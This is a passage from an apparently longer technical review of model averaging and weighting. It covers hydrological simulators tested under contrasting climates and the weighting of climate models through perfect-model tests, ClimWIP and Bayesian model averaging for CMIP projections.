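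Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed testing a simulator on a task as hard as the one it will be used for. For forecasts in a changed climate, Klemeš recommended a differential split-sample test, which calibrates the simulator on, say, wet years and validates it on dry ones. For forecasts of a river without measurements, the recommendation was to calibrate on one river and validate on a neighbouring one. The hardest test changes both the river and the climate. Klemeš considered the power of these tests modest. Even complete success in them is necessary but not sufficient for a simulator to be adequate.

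In *Multi-model ensemble hydrologic prediction using Bayesian model averaging*, Duan, Ajami and colleagues (2007) ran three simulators on Bird Creek in Oklahoma, the Leaf River in Mississippi and the French Broad River in North Carolina, whose climates range from semi-arid to wet. They tuned each simulator three times, to match high flows, low flows and all flows equally, which gave an ensemble of nine. They then used the ordinary test, fitting the mixture weights to roughly five to eight years of daily flows and validating them on two to eight later years.

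They first used one set of nine weights for each river. They then fitted a separate set for each flow range, with four ranges at Bird Creek and six on the other rivers, so that one simulator could have the most weight during floods and another when the river was low. The table shows how much each version reduced the RMSE compared with the best single member of the ensemble.

| River | One set, calibration | One set, validation | By flow range, calibration | By flow range, validation |
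|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Creek | 10.8% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 5.7% |
| Leaf River | 1.3% | −0.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| French Broad | 6.8% | 2.3% | 6.3% | 2.1% |

Separate weights for each flow range raised the average gain from 6.3% to 10.4% in the calibration period, but only from 2.4% to 2.6% in the validation period. Overfitting is the likely reason. On the Leaf River, six ranges required 54 weights, and the lowest range contained only about 290 days, with errors that probably persisted from one day to the next. A forecaster would also have to choose a set of weights before knowing the flow.

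The averaged forecasts did better on other measures. With one set of weights, the average improvement in mean absolute error was larger in the validation period than in the calibration period. The full forecast distributions also scored 19% to 41% better than the raw ensemble in the validation period. But Duan and colleagues used consecutive periods not chosen for contrast, so their results are better evidence about overfitting than about whether the weights carry over to different conditions.

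### Wet and dry years in Ireland

*Transferability of hydrological models and ensemble averaging methods between contrasting climatic periods* (Broderick, Matthews and colleagues, 2016) describes a test that can separate the two problems. The test used six simulators, with 4 to 15 adjustable parameters each, and records from 1970 to 2010 for 37 Irish catchments (areas of land that each drain to a particular point on a river).

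For each catchment, they calibrated the simulators and the weights on the wettest, third-wettest and fifth-wettest years. They held back the second-, fourth- and sixth-wettest years as an independent control period, and divided the driest years in the same way. They could then forecast the held-back wet years twice, after calibrating once on other wet years and once on dry years. Since both forecasts cover the same years, any difference between them must come from the calibration and not from some years being harder to forecast. The wet years had 23% to 50% more rain than the dry ones, depending on the catchment.

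A second group of tests used years classified by their seasonal rainfall pattern, such as a wet winter and a dry summer. Each of the four patterns had two years for calibration and two for validation. Including the tests on annual rainfall, there were 20 tests, six on years similar to the calibration years and 14 on contrasting years.

Broderick and colleagues compared four ways of combining the simulators:

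- The simple mean gives each simulator the same weight.
- Akaike weights are proportional to $\exp(-\mathrm{AIC}_k/2)$, where $\mathrm{AIC}_k = -2\log\hat{L}_k + 2d_k$. This is the BIC formula with a different penalty for parameters, so of the four methods it is the closest to likelihood weights.
- Their version of BMA uses fitted mixture weights. It puts a skewed distribution around each simulator's output, with a variance that increases with the flow.
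- Granger-Ramanathan averaging is a regression of the observed flows on the simulators' outputs.

The regression chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_k w_k f_k(x_i)\Big)^2.$$

Some versions allow negative weights or add a bias correction. Broderick and colleagues required positive weights that sum to one and did not correct for bias.

They scored the combined forecasts by their Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, a standard measure in hydrology:

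$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and always forecasting the average flow $\bar y$ scores 0. Floods dominate this score because it squares the errors, so they also computed it from the cube roots of the flows to give low flows more influence.

The next table shows the percentage of catchments in which each method beat the best single simulator, averaged over the six tests on similar years and the 14 on contrasting years.

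| Method | Flow, similar years | Flow, contrasting years | Cube root, similar years | Cube root, contrasting years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 17% | 19% | 41% | 44% |
| Akaike weights | 5% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| BMA | 46% | 40% | 83% | 76% |
| Granger-Ramanathan | 69% | 64% | 78% | 66% |

Depending on the test and score, the regression beat the best single simulator in 51% to 86% of catchments. BMA did so in 30% to 54% of catchments on the ordinary score, but in 57% to 95% on the cube-root score. The difference probably arises because the regression chooses weights that minimise the same squared errors used in the ordinary score, while BMA's variance increases with the flow, so an error of a given size affects its weights less during a flood.

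Both methods did worse when the weights came from contrasting years, by 5 to 12 percentage points. The simple mean, which has no fitted weights, did slightly better. This suggests that the fitted weights lost some of their value, but the evidence is not very strong. The simulators' parameters also came from the contrasting years, so the weights were not the only thing that changed. The results also depended on the direction of the change. When forecasting wet years, BMA beat the best simulator in 46% of catchments after calibration on wet years and in 32% after calibration on dry ones. When forecasting dry years, it did so in 41% after calibration on dry years and in 49% after calibration on wet ones. The fall from 46% to 32% is only five catchments out of 37, and catchments on one island share much of their weather.

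Beating the best single simulator is a hard standard, because a forecaster doesn't know in advance which one it will be. It is especially hard for Akaike weights, which tend to put nearly all the weight on one simulator and so can do little better than tie with the best. A fairer comparison is with all six simulators. Always picking the best would beat five of the six, or 83%. In the tests on annual rainfall, Akaike weights beat 74% to 82% of the simulators on the ordinary score, so they usually favoured a good one. The simple mean did about as well on that score (76% to 82%) and clearly better on the cube-root score (86% to 90%, against 63% to 71% for Akaike weights).

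The ranking of the simulators mostly stayed the same between similar and contrasting years, as the stationarity assumption requires. In the tests between wet and dry years, either HBV or GR4J came first in 118 of 148 comparisons on the ordinary score. HBV tended to do better where rain runs off the land quickly, and GR4J where groundwater supplies more of the flow. The ranking was much less consistent when Broderick and colleagues judged the simulators by total water volume.

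The size of the errors carried over less well. The largest efficiency loss for any simulator was 15% in the tests between wet and dry years and 46% in the seasonal tests. Most of the largest seasonal losses came when the validation years had dry winters. In such cases, forecast intervals based on the calibration errors would be too narrow even if the weights were reasonable.

Broderick and colleagues recommend the regression over BMA because it performs about as well and takes much less computing. They acknowledge that BMA has the advantage of describing uncertainty. But they scored only the central forecasts, so their results don't show whether BMA's 90% intervals keep their coverage when the climate changes.

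### Twenty simulators and a changing leader

The best simulator changed more often in *Multimodel evaluation of twenty lumped hydrological models under contrasted climate conditions* (Seiller, Anctil and Perrin, 2012), which tested twenty simulators on two catchments, Au Saumon in Quebec and Schlehdorf in Bavaria. Both receive a lot of snow, so their river flow depends on temperature as well as rainfall. The researchers therefore chose five years for each of four climates and validated each calibration on the opposite climate. For example, they tested simulators calibrated on dry, warm years against wet, cold ones.

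A different simulator came first in each of the four Quebec tests. In Bavaria, one simulator came first in two tests and two others came first in one each. The plain average of all twenty simulators beat the best single simulator in all four Quebec tests, but in only one of the four in Bavaria. The differences were small. On an efficiency score computed from the square roots of the flows, the average was 0.01 to 0.03 higher in Quebec and, where it lost, 0.01 or 0.02 lower in Bavaria. The benefit was also small in tests published in 2026 on 559 American river basins, where combinations drawn from 78 models were only slightly more accurate than one carefully chosen model.

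The average's narrow losses to the best simulator in Bavaria are still a good result for someone choosing a simulator in advance. The best simulator in one test was usually not the best in the next, and a poor choice could score much lower. In the Bavarian test that moved from wet and cold years to dry and warm ones, the best simulator scored 0.81, the average 0.79, the median simulator 0.66 and the worst 0.05. In Quebec, the median was never more than 0.05 below the best, so a likelihood weight near one on the wrong simulator would often have lowered the score only slightly.

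Seiller and colleagues also tried more than a million subsets of five or more simulators. About 6% of the subsets in Quebec and 7% in Bavaria beat the average of all twenty in all four tests. But they found these subsets by searching the validation results, so the scores are probably too favourable, and measuring the bias would require new data. Which subsets did well also depended on the catchment, and Seiller and colleagues considered only the full average a useful option for both.

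### Australia's Millennium drought

The Millennium drought in south-eastern Australia, from about 1997 to 2009, was a longer and harsher test. Trotter, Saft and colleagues (2021), in *"Naïve" inclusion of diverse climates in calibration is not sufficient*, studied 155 catchments in Victoria with five simulators. In two-thirds of the catchments, the relationship between rainfall and river flow changed during the drought, and only half of those catchments had recovered ten years after it ended.

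Simulators calibrated on the years before the drought overestimated the flow during it. Practitioners often assume that including the drought in the calibration data will fix this, so Trotter and colleagues recalibrated the simulators with those years included. The drought then made up 29% of the calibration period on average. They evaluated the simulators on the same drought years, which should have made the test easier.

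Adding the drought years to the calibration data hardly improved accuracy, as measured by the Kling-Gupta efficiency, another score on which 1 is perfect. Without those years, the median score across catchments ranged from 0.17 for GR4J to 0.63 for a simulator called IHACRES. Adding them raised the medians by only 0.012 on average, which closed about 2% of the gap to simulators calibrated on the drought alone. The simulators could therefore match the drought much better if they didn't also have to match the earlier years.

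A simulator's rank in one region may also be a poor guide to its rank in another. GR4J was one of the two best simulators in Ireland and among the best in Quebec, but it had the lowest median in the Victorian drought. IHACRES had the worst average rank of the twenty simulators in Quebec and the highest median in Victoria. The studies used different scores and somewhat different versions of the simulators, which may partly explain the reversal.

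Trotter and colleagues tested simulators one at a time, but their result also matters for averaging, because better weights can't remove an error that every simulator makes in the same direction. If the true flow is 100 units and three simulators give 120, 140 and 160, any average with positive weights that sum to one will be at least 120. A bias correction could remove the error, but the analyst would have to estimate it from a period with the same bias.

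They suggest calibrating separately for dry and wet periods, or giving both equal emphasis. Where a catchment's behaviour has changed drastically, they think hydrologists will probably need new simulators that can represent the change.

### Finding when a simulator stops being credible

Time-windowed Bayesian model evidence is a way to find short failures that a score for the whole calibration period can hide. It is the marginal likelihood of the observations in a window of $\tau$ days ending on day $t$:

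$$E_k(t) = \int p(y_{t-\tau+1}, \dots, y_t \mid M_k, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid M_k)\,d\theta.$$

The analyst moves the window forward one day at a time and plots the evidence for each window. These values are hard to interpret on their own because they depend on the window's length and on how uncertain the simulator's output is at that time. For comparison, the analyst runs the simulator with randomly chosen parameters, treats each output as if it were the observed record, and computes its windowed evidence. This gives the range of values to expect if the simulator is right. If the real observations give a value below that range, the simulator is no longer credible for that window, and BMA weights alone could not show this.

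Hydrologists tested the method on a simulator of water in volcanic soil near Lake Taupo, New Zealand. They first created artificial records with known errors. In one, the simulator's input included three rainfalls that had not occurred at the site. Windows of ten days or more revealed the first two errors, but not the third, which involved little rain. Five-day windows did not clearly reveal any of them, because their effects were hard to distinguish from measurement noise and parameter uncertainty.

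A window can also be too short to reveal an error. If it falls entirely within a period of error, other parameter values may fit that period well, and the evidence recovers although the simulator is still wrong. A longer window also includes days outside that period, so a single set of parameters has to explain both. The analysts therefore compared windows of 5, 10, 15 and 20 days and looked for drops in the evidence that became clearer as the window grew.

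With the real measurements, the evidence from 20-day windows fell below the expected range in three periods, each lasting about three weeks. The simulator's errors were shorter than this, because the evidence stays low while any part of the window overlaps an error. In one case, the evidence from a 10-day window stayed low for about 14 days, which implies roughly four days of error. The drops tended to come when rain suddenly ended a dry spell. The simulator could represent soil drying out but not soil getting wet quickly, possibly because it did not include the large pores through which water can drain fast.

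This kind of diagnosis can help in judging whether a simulator's past weight should carry over to the future. If a simulator fails mainly when heavy rain follows a dry spell, and such events are likely to become more common, its past weight is probably too high for the future. But the method takes a lot of computation, and this application used 900,000 runs of the simulator. It also needs observations, so it can't detect a failure under conditions that have not yet occurred.

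### Past contrasts and future change

Differential tests are most useful for rejecting simulators and weights. If weights estimated from wet years give poor forecasts for dry years, there is little reason to trust them in a drier climate. Good forecasts support using the weights only under changes of about the same size and kind as the one tested.

The contrasts available between past periods are fairly small. In the Irish records, no three-year period was more than 20% wetter or drier than the 1976–2005 average. The warm and cold years in the Quebec and Bavarian tests differed by at most about 1.4 degrees. Seiller and colleagues note that past periods may differ less from each other than the present does from the future.

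The length of a dry period also matters. The Irish, Quebec and Bavarian tests used individual years chosen from across the record to maximise the contrast. But a few dry years scattered among wetter ones may not affect soil and groundwater the way a long drought does. The Victorian records before 1997 contained many short dry spells, and Trotter and colleagues point out that these were not enough to prepare simulators for thirteen years of drought. A differential test on those spells could have given a reassuring result just before the simulators failed.

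A simulator can also score well on past flows in a river with a strong seasonal cycle just by reproducing that cycle. Hydrologists who compared 18 models in 2025 found that high scores were relatively easy to get in many tropical, alpine and polar regions, but almost all the models were worse there at simulating differences between years and longer-term change. A likelihood computed from daily flows would likewise be higher for a simulator that matches the seasonal cycle.

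Machine-learning models may need differential tests even more than conventional models do. Behfar, Booij and Nourani compared two river models of each type. Both types responded well to rainfall, but the conventional models did better when the climate differed between calibration and validation. Forecasters already combine machine-learning models to project climate impacts. For example, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used BMA on an ensemble of deep-learning models in *Assessing climate change impacts on streamflow in upper Han River Basin*.

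Some hydrologists have responded by letting the weights vary. *Identifying and Interpreting Hydrological Model Structural Nonstationarity* uses BMA to check whether the best combination of two river models, Xinanjiang and GR4J, changes over time, and reports better simulations when the combination can vary.

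## Climate projections, where the future cannot be checked

River forecasters can test weights fitted to wet years on dry years because the record contains both. Climate scientists fit weights to a few decades of observations and apply them to conditions outside that record. In RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario common in this work, the heating from human activity reaches 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100, about three times its present level. No period with thermometer records comes close to that level, so climate scientists have no comparable period to hold back for validation.

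Most of the models come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research groups around the world run the same experiments. CMIP5 and CMIP6 are its fifth and sixth rounds, and CMIP6 supplied the models for the IPCC's 2021 report.

### When past behaviour bears on future warming

Weights based on past temperatures can improve a forecast of warming only if the models' past temperatures are related to how much they warm later. Sansom and colleagues express the relationship as a slope. If model $k$ has average temperature $H_k$ in a past period and $F_k$ in a future one, and the averages across the models are $\mu_H$ and $\mu_F$, then the model's expected warming is

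$$\mathrm{E}[F_k - H_k \mid H_k] = (\mu_F - \mu_H) + (\beta - 1)(H_k - \mu_H).$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the last term vanishes, and a model's past temperature does not help predict how much it will warm. Weighting the models by past temperature would then change the forecast of warming only by chance. If $\beta$ is 0.4, a model that starts 1 degree colder than average warms by 0.6 degrees more than average, so knowing the real starting temperature helps predict the real warming.

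Sansom and colleagues estimated $\beta$ separately for each part of the Arctic from 13 CMIP5 models, comparing the winters of 1975–2005 with those of 2069–2099. Near Devon Island in northern Canada, $\beta$ was 0.4, with a 90% interval from 0.2 to 0.7. Because the real climate there was probably 3.7 degrees warmer than the model average, the expected warming fell from 6.6 degrees to 4.4 and its standard deviation from 3.9 to 3.2. North of Svalbard, $\beta$ was 1.4, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.0, which includes 1. The correction added 1.1 degrees of warming, but its plausible range was −1.6 to 4.8 degrees, so the past observations hardly constrained the forecast.

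Near Devon Island the colder models warm more, while near Svalbard they seem to warm less, so a single set of weights can't suit both places. Climate scientists usually compute one weight per model from its performance across a whole region, and Sansom and colleagues point out that this can miss the relationship between a model's temperature and its warming even where it is strong. They add that a weighted forecast tends to stay too close to the ensemble average unless nearly all the weight falls on the models closest to the observations.

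The relationship can depend on which models are in the ensemble. An earlier analysis of 22 models found a much weaker relationship in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska. Sansom and colleagues traced the difference to four models that their own analysis left out. Two were much too warm in the past and two much too cold, but all four later warmed by similar amounts. Sansom and colleagues therefore want a physical explanation before anyone applies such a relationship to the real Earth. Sea ice explains the relationship near Devon Island, but they call it an open question why the models also show one around western Siberia.

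How much weighting can narrow a forecast depends on how strongly past and future behaviour are correlated across the models. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, then knowing the past exactly multiplies the standard deviation of the future by $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$. A correlation of 0.5 narrows the forecast by 13%, and one of 0.8 narrows it by 40%. Olson and colleagues report that earlier work found correlations of up to about 0.8, in some regions, between the year-to-year variability of a model's summer temperatures and how its summers later change. This is a reason to include variability in the weights, but the correlations come from models and can't be checked against the real Earth, which provides only one case.

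### Perfect-model tests

The usual substitute for future observations is a perfect-model test, which goes as follows:

1. Choose one climate model and treat its output as the truth.
2. Weight the other models by how well they match its simulated past.
3. Use the weighted models to forecast its simulated future.
4. Compare the forecast with that future, then repeat with the next model as the truth.

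An ensemble of 29 models gives 29 trials, all with a known answer for the end of the century.

Olson and colleagues use these trials both to check their method and to set its main parameter. They assume that if model $i$ is right, the real long-term trend is

$$y = x_i + f\,\varepsilon,$$

where $x_i$ is the model's trend and $\varepsilon$ is a typical difference between one model's trend and that of the model most like it. The error expansion factor $f$ scales this difference up or down. A larger $f$ makes the weights more equal and the forecast wider. They increase or decrease $f$ until the 90% intervals contain the "true" model's future in about 90% of the trials.

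They then compared weights based only on the trend with weights that also used the size of the fluctuations around the trend and their lag-1 autocorrelation. In the table, each arrow goes from the trend-only result to the result with variability included. Overturning, measured in millions of cubic metres per second (Sv), is the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north. The overturning index is a temperature difference used as a proxy for it.

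| Quantity | Calibration period | Forecast period | Average width of 90% interval | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic overturning | 1880–2004 | 2060–2099 | 9.53 → 9.46 Sv | 2.30 → 2.06 Sv |
| Korean summer temperature | 1973–2005 | 2081–2100 | 4.34 → 3.23°C | 1.01 → 0.88°C |
| Same, longer calibration | 1950–2005 | 2081–2100 | 4.28 → 3.60°C | 0.96 → 0.79°C |
| Winter temperature of the East Sea (Sea of Japan) | 1941–2000 | 2061–2100 | 3.40 → 2.90°C | 0.86 → 0.78°C |
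| Overturning index | 1880–1945 | 1965–2004 | 1.42 → 1.44°C | 0.23 → 0.23°C |
| Overturning index, real observations | 1880–1945 | 1965–2004 | 1.42 → 1.43°C | 0.42 → 0.41°C |

Adding variability reduced the error in the first four experiments and narrowed the intervals, though only slightly for the overturning circulation. It made practically no difference in the last two. The final row shows the only experiment in which Olson and colleagues used real observations both to weight the models and to score the forecast. Every clear improvement therefore came from forecasting a simulated future.

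This is weak evidence against the method, because the final row comes from a single trial and the corresponding test among the models showed no gain either. Olson and colleagues note that greenhouse heating was weaker in 1965–2004 than in the future scenarios. In the experiments that did show a gain, they also saw a relationship between a model's variability and its later change, and they suspect that the size of the gain depends on the strength of that relationship. This fits Sansom and colleagues' argument.

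The comparison also leaves out equal weights. Both columns of results come from unequally weighted forecasts, so the tests suggest that variability is worth adding to a trend-based weight, but they can't show that either set of weights beats equal weights.

After the tests, Olson and colleagues weighted 29 CMIP5 models against Korean weather-station records from 1973 to 2005 and projected summer daily maximum temperatures for 2081–2100 under RCP8.5. With weights based only on the trend, the average projected warming was 4.9 degrees, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 7.3. Including variability raised the average to 5.6 degrees and the most probable value from 5.3 to 6.6, and narrowed the interval to 3.2–7.5. In the Korean tests, models with larger year-to-year fluctuations tended to warm more, and the observed fluctuations presumably gave those models more weight.

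The narrower interval depends on $f$, which the tests determined only loosely. For the same 29 models and the same future period, the version with variability needed an $f$ of 0.75 when the calibration period began in 1973 and 2.3 when it began in 1950. Olson and colleagues used the larger value for the real projection, to be cautious. They also used one $f$ for errors in the past trend, in variability and in the future, and acknowledge that this assumes the three are linked. This is another form of the stationarity assumption, applied to the size of the errors.

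### How ClimWIP sets its width

ClimWIP, the weighting scheme that uses the average squared error in place of the sum, chooses its width parameter in a similar way. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, applied it to 33 CMIP6 models with the weights

$$w_i \propto \frac{\exp(-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2)}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \exp(-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2)}.$$

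Here $D_i$ measures how far model $i$ is from the observations of 1980–2014, and $S_{ij}$ measures how far it is from model $j$. The denominator is larger for a model that is close to many others, which reduces its weight.

A small $\sigma_D$ gives a few models nearly all the weight. Brunner and colleagues therefore chose the smallest value at which 80% of the models, each treated in turn as the truth, fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the weighted forecast. They did not choose $\sigma_D$ from the past alone because a better fit to the past does not necessarily improve the forecast. The tests gave values from 0.35 to 0.58, depending on the scenario and the part of the century, and the team used the average, 0.43.

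If one model's distance from the observations is 0.5 and another's is 1.0, then, ignoring the denominator, the second gets 1.7% as much weight as the first when $\sigma_D$ is 0.43. It gets 0.2% as much when $\sigma_D$ is 0.35 and 11% when it is 0.58. Brunner and colleagues report that using the average had no strong influence on their projections, which is plausible when the weight is spread over many models.

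They also used perfect-model tests to decide what $D_i$ should measure. The recent warming trend was most strongly related to future warming, but it varied about as much between runs of one model as between different models, so a good match could easily be luck. The best compromise gave the trend half the influence and divided the rest among maps of temperature, air pressure and the variability of each. They removed each model's overall temperature bias from the comparison because it isn't correlated with projected warming.

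For a harder test, they treated each of 27 CMIP5 models as the truth and forecast it with the CMIP6 ensemble, leaving out the CMIP6 models most directly related to it. The weights typically improved the CRPS-based skill score by 12% to 22% over equal weighting, depending on the scenario and period. In about 15% of cases they made the forecast worse, by up to about 25%. The worst case was MIROC-ESM, whose simulated past favoured models with less warming, although it later warmed more than the unweighted average.

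Brunner and colleagues accept that the real observations could mislead in the same way, but they argue that using several measures makes a model less likely to get a high weight through one accidental match. They also caution against choosing a version only because it has the largest average gain, since the largest gains often came from tests that predicted a model far from the rest of the ensemble. They expect the real climate to be closer to the middle, partly because developers tune their models to observations, so the real gain may be smaller than the average in the tests.

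Weights based on real observations lowered the projected warming from 1995–2014 to 2081–2100 in a high-emissions scenario from 4.1 degrees to 3.7. The 66% range narrowed by 13%, to 3.1–4.6 degrees. The highest-weighted model got a weight of 0.13, about four times an equal share, and the three lowest got around 0.001 each. Most of the models that lost a lot of weight project unusually fast warming.

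### Is the Earth like another model?

A perfect-model test tunes the forecast to the differences among models. The tuned forecast has the right coverage for the real world only if the Earth differs from the models about as much as they differ from each other. If all the models lack the same process, the test will not reveal the omission, whichever model is treated as the truth.

Suppose the models' errors are normally distributed and a perfect-model test has produced 90% intervals with exactly 90% coverage. If all the models also share an error as large as the typical difference between them, the same intervals will contain the real outcome only 76% of the time. Sansom and colleagues used earlier expert judgement to set their allowance for shared error, $\kappa$, to 1.2 for surface temperature, meaning that the Earth's typical distance from the average model is 20% greater than a model's.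 With that value, coverage would be 83%.

Related models can also make the test too easy. If the ensemble still contains a close relative of the model treated as the truth, the relative will match that model's past, receive a high weight and then match its future. Brunner and colleagues therefore removed direct relatives, although they concede that their CMIP5 test was still not fully independent. The tests could also err in the opposite direction, making the intervals wider than necessary, because they count models that warm implausibly fast as possible truths.

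The tests are still useful for rejecting methods. A weighting scheme that can't forecast another climate model, built on much the same physics, is unlikely to do better with the Earth. *On judging the credibility of climate predictions* (Otto, Ferro and colleagues, 2013) proposes a related approach, in which past performance on a different prediction problem sets a bound on how much to trust a climate prediction. By this reasoning, if the Earth is at least as hard to forecast as a CMIP5 model, there is at least about a 15% chance that ClimWIP's weights make the forecast worse.

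### Past skill and later skill in real temperatures

Real observations can at least show whether the models that best matched one part of the twentieth century also best matched the next. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, tested this on 17 models from the generation behind the IPCC's 2007 report. They ranked the models by their temperature error over 20 years, averaged the best few, and compared the result with observations from the following 20 years. They then moved both periods forward by one year and repeated the test, continuing until they reached 1999.

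For global temperature, the selected models did no better than the average of all 17, and slightly worse than groups of the same size picked at random. Selecting two to five models did slightly better on average for Siberia, but beat the full ensemble in only 62% of the test periods. For Europe, selection did worse.

The rankings hardly persisted. On average, 62% of the eight best models for global temperature dropped out of the top eight in the next period. Random ranking would give 53%, since nine of the 17 places are outside the top eight. The figure was 59% with 30-year periods and 46% with 10-year periods.

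Reifen and Toumi speculate that different processes dominate in different periods, so a model with good sea ice may do well in one period and a model with a good tropical Pacific in another. If so, the stationarity assumption failed within a single century. But chance could produce the same pattern. The real climate and each model run fluctuate naturally over 20 years, and greenhouse warming was small for much of the century. A model could have the lowest error in one period because its fluctuations happened to match the observed ones, and that advantage would not persist. The century also contains only five separate 20-year periods, so the many overlapping tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

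They anticipated the objection that recent decades are more relevant because greenhouse gases now have more influence. For 10-year averages tested within 1980–1999, the best selection had an error of 0.05 degrees, compared with 0.06 for the full ensemble, and the selection was more accurate in 60% of 11 overlapping tests. They acknowledged that they judged the models mainly on average temperature and that other criteria might work better.

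Later work found the longer warming trend more promising. *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* reports that a CMIP6 model's trend from 1970 to 2014 correlates well with its future warming, and that weights based on the trend did well in a perfect-model test. This is consistent with Reifen and Toumi, because 45 years of strong greenhouse heating should contain much more information about a model's response than 20 years early in the century.

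### Projecting to 2100 from nine years of observations

Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, use a much shorter record, the observed temperatures from 2016 to 2024. For each of 37 CMIP6 models, they fit a straight line relating simulated global temperature to the total carbon dioxide emitted so far. The slope of the line is the warming per unit of emissions, which climate scientists call the transient climate response to cumulative emissions. Jiang and colleagues then weight each model by how closely its line matches the observed temperatures.

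Under the BIC approximation, each model's weight is proportional to $\hat\sigma_k^{-9}$, where $\hat\sigma_k$ is the root-mean-square of the part of its errors that the previous year's error does not predict. Because the exponent is only 9, the weights stay fairly even. A model whose $\hat\sigma_k$ is 17% larger than another's still gets about a quarter as much weight. The largest weight was 0.11, compared with 0.03 under equal weighting, and seven models got almost no weight.

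The weighted average slope was 0.58 degrees per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a 90% interval from 0.37 to 0.79. The IPCC's estimate is 0.45, with a range from 0.27 to 0.63. Jiang and colleagues call the IPCC range a 90% interval, but by their own figures it is the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, or about a 68% interval. The IPCC's 90% interval would be 0.15 to 0.75. Jiang and colleagues' interval is therefore narrower, as they say, although the published ranges seem to suggest the opposite.

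The two slopes may also measure different things. The IPCC's figure is the warming from carbon dioxide alone. The scenario simulations that Jiang and colleagues used also include methane, other greenhouse gases and changes in particle pollution, so the slope of a line fitted against carbon dioxide emissions includes the warming from all of these. This difference, rather than the weights, could explain part of the gap between 0.45 and 0.58.

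For 2100, they combined the slope with 1,000 possible paths of future emissions. The median projection was 2.67 degrees, with a 90% interval from 2.12 to 3.34. The same calculation with the IPCC's slope gave 2.39 degrees, with an interval from 1.73 to 3.16. Uncertainty about the slope and the other fitted parameters contributed 43% of the variance, future emissions 36%, and year-to-year variation the rest.

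Nine years of temperatures alone provide little information about the slope. If emissions are 40 billion tonnes a year and natural fluctuations independently move each year's temperature by about 0.1 degrees, a slope estimated from nine yearly temperatures has a standard error of 0.32, more than twice the difference between 0.45 and 0.58. At that rate of emissions, the difference amounts to about 0.04 degrees of warming over the nine years, which is hard to distinguish from the fluctuations. By 2100 it amounts to 0.28 degrees, judging by the two median projections.

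The weights depend on the height of a model's line over those nine years as well as its slope. Jiang and colleagues describe the temperatures as departures from the 1961–1990 average, and on that scale a model whose line is too high has already warmed too much. The height therefore carries some information about earlier decades. But a line can also be too high because of a natural fluctuation, or because the model's errors have cancelled differently from those of the real climate.

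Most of the confidence that the weights will carry over to the future must come from physics. Jiang and colleagues point to the well-established finding that warming is nearly proportional to cumulative emissions, whichever path the emissions take. If that holds until 2100, a slope of warming against cumulative emissions that is right today will still be right then, which makes the stationarity assumption much easier to defend than it would be for a general performance score. However, the right slope still has to be identified from only nine observations, which can't do that very well.

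Jiang and colleagues ran two checks against real temperatures. In the first, they used the weights from 2016–2024 to reconstruct the warming from 1961 to 2014. The observed temperatures followed the predicted trend and stayed largely within the intervals. This supports the straight-line relationship over half a century, which a perfect-model test could not do. It is weaker evidence for the weights, because the IPCC's slope of 0.45 is only one standard deviation below their estimate, and temperatures that followed that slope would probably have fallen inside the intervals too. The models' developers had also seen most of that record.

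In the second check, Jiang and colleagues set the weights on data from 2016 up to 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021, and forecast the remaining years to 2024. The first of these four tests uses only three years of observations to set the weights. Together, the tests produce 18 yearly forecasts, but they cover only six different years, 2019 to 2024. Over so short a period, natural fluctuation accounts for most of the interval's width, and the slope hardly affects it. Jiang and colleagues report good accuracy and appropriate coverage but give no percentage, and they did not repeat either check with equal weights.

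They present the method as more transparent than the IPCC's, which relies on expert judgement and is hard to validate statistically. That is fair, since anyone can recompute the weights. They also acknowledge that errors in the observed temperatures would pass into the weights. But the paper's main text doesn't give the equally weighted slope, so readers can't see how much the nine observations changed it.

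Jiang and colleagues report higher projections than those of the unweighted CMIP6 ensemble, whereas Brunner and colleagues' weights lowered the projections. The two teams used overlapping sets of models but different years, measurements and formulas. Observational weighting evidently doesn't consistently raise or lower projections.

### Choosing a variable and a region

The effect of such choices can be larger for local projections. In *Assessing sensitivities of climate model weighting to multiple methods, variables, and domains*, Wootten, Massoud and colleagues (2023) weighted 26 CMIP5 models for the south-central United States in 48 ways. They combined two versions of the model output (the original and one adjusted to finer local detail), four weighting schemes, two observed variables (rainfall and daily high temperature) and three areas (the whole region, Louisiana and New Mexico). One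 scheme was BMA in the sense common in climate research, which, as Grusdt and colleagues explain, fits the ensemble as a whole. Wootten and colleagues then applied each set of weights to both variables in all three areas, which gave 288 projections for 2070–2099.

Weights based on Louisiana's rainfall produced a wetter and cooler projection for the region than other weights did, while weights based on New Mexico's temperatures produced a drier and warmer one. Weights based on the whole region produced a projection in between. A water manager could therefore get a different projection by changing which state's records set the weights, without changing the models or the emissions scenario.

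Wootten and colleagues say they did not try to find out which weights would forecast best. They suggest choosing a weighting strategy to suit the user's needs, and they find that weighting narrowed the original spread. But we can't tell from a user's needs which projection is more accurate, and the narrower range from any one strategy leaves out the disagreement between strategies. Olson and colleagues recommend publishing equally weighted projections beside the weighted ones, whatever weighting scheme is used.

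### The IPCC and models that warm too fast

The IPCC's 2007 report gave its models equal weight. It said that the question of what a model's accuracy about the past implies for its projections was "just beginning to be addressed". Reifen and Toumi supported equal weighting for the models of that time. The United States moved towards explicit weights before the IPCC did, and its Fourth National Climate Assessment weighted models by performance and independence.

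The IPCC changed its approach in 2021 because of the "hot models". For global temperature, it relied on a range of climate sensitivity assessed from physical understanding, the instrumental record and ancient climates. Jiang and colleagues report that its estimate of warming per unit of emissions left out some models that experts judged extreme and weighted the rest equally. They object that such judgements are hard to test. But ancient climates include much larger changes than the instrumental record does, and weights based on nine recent years don't include that evidence.

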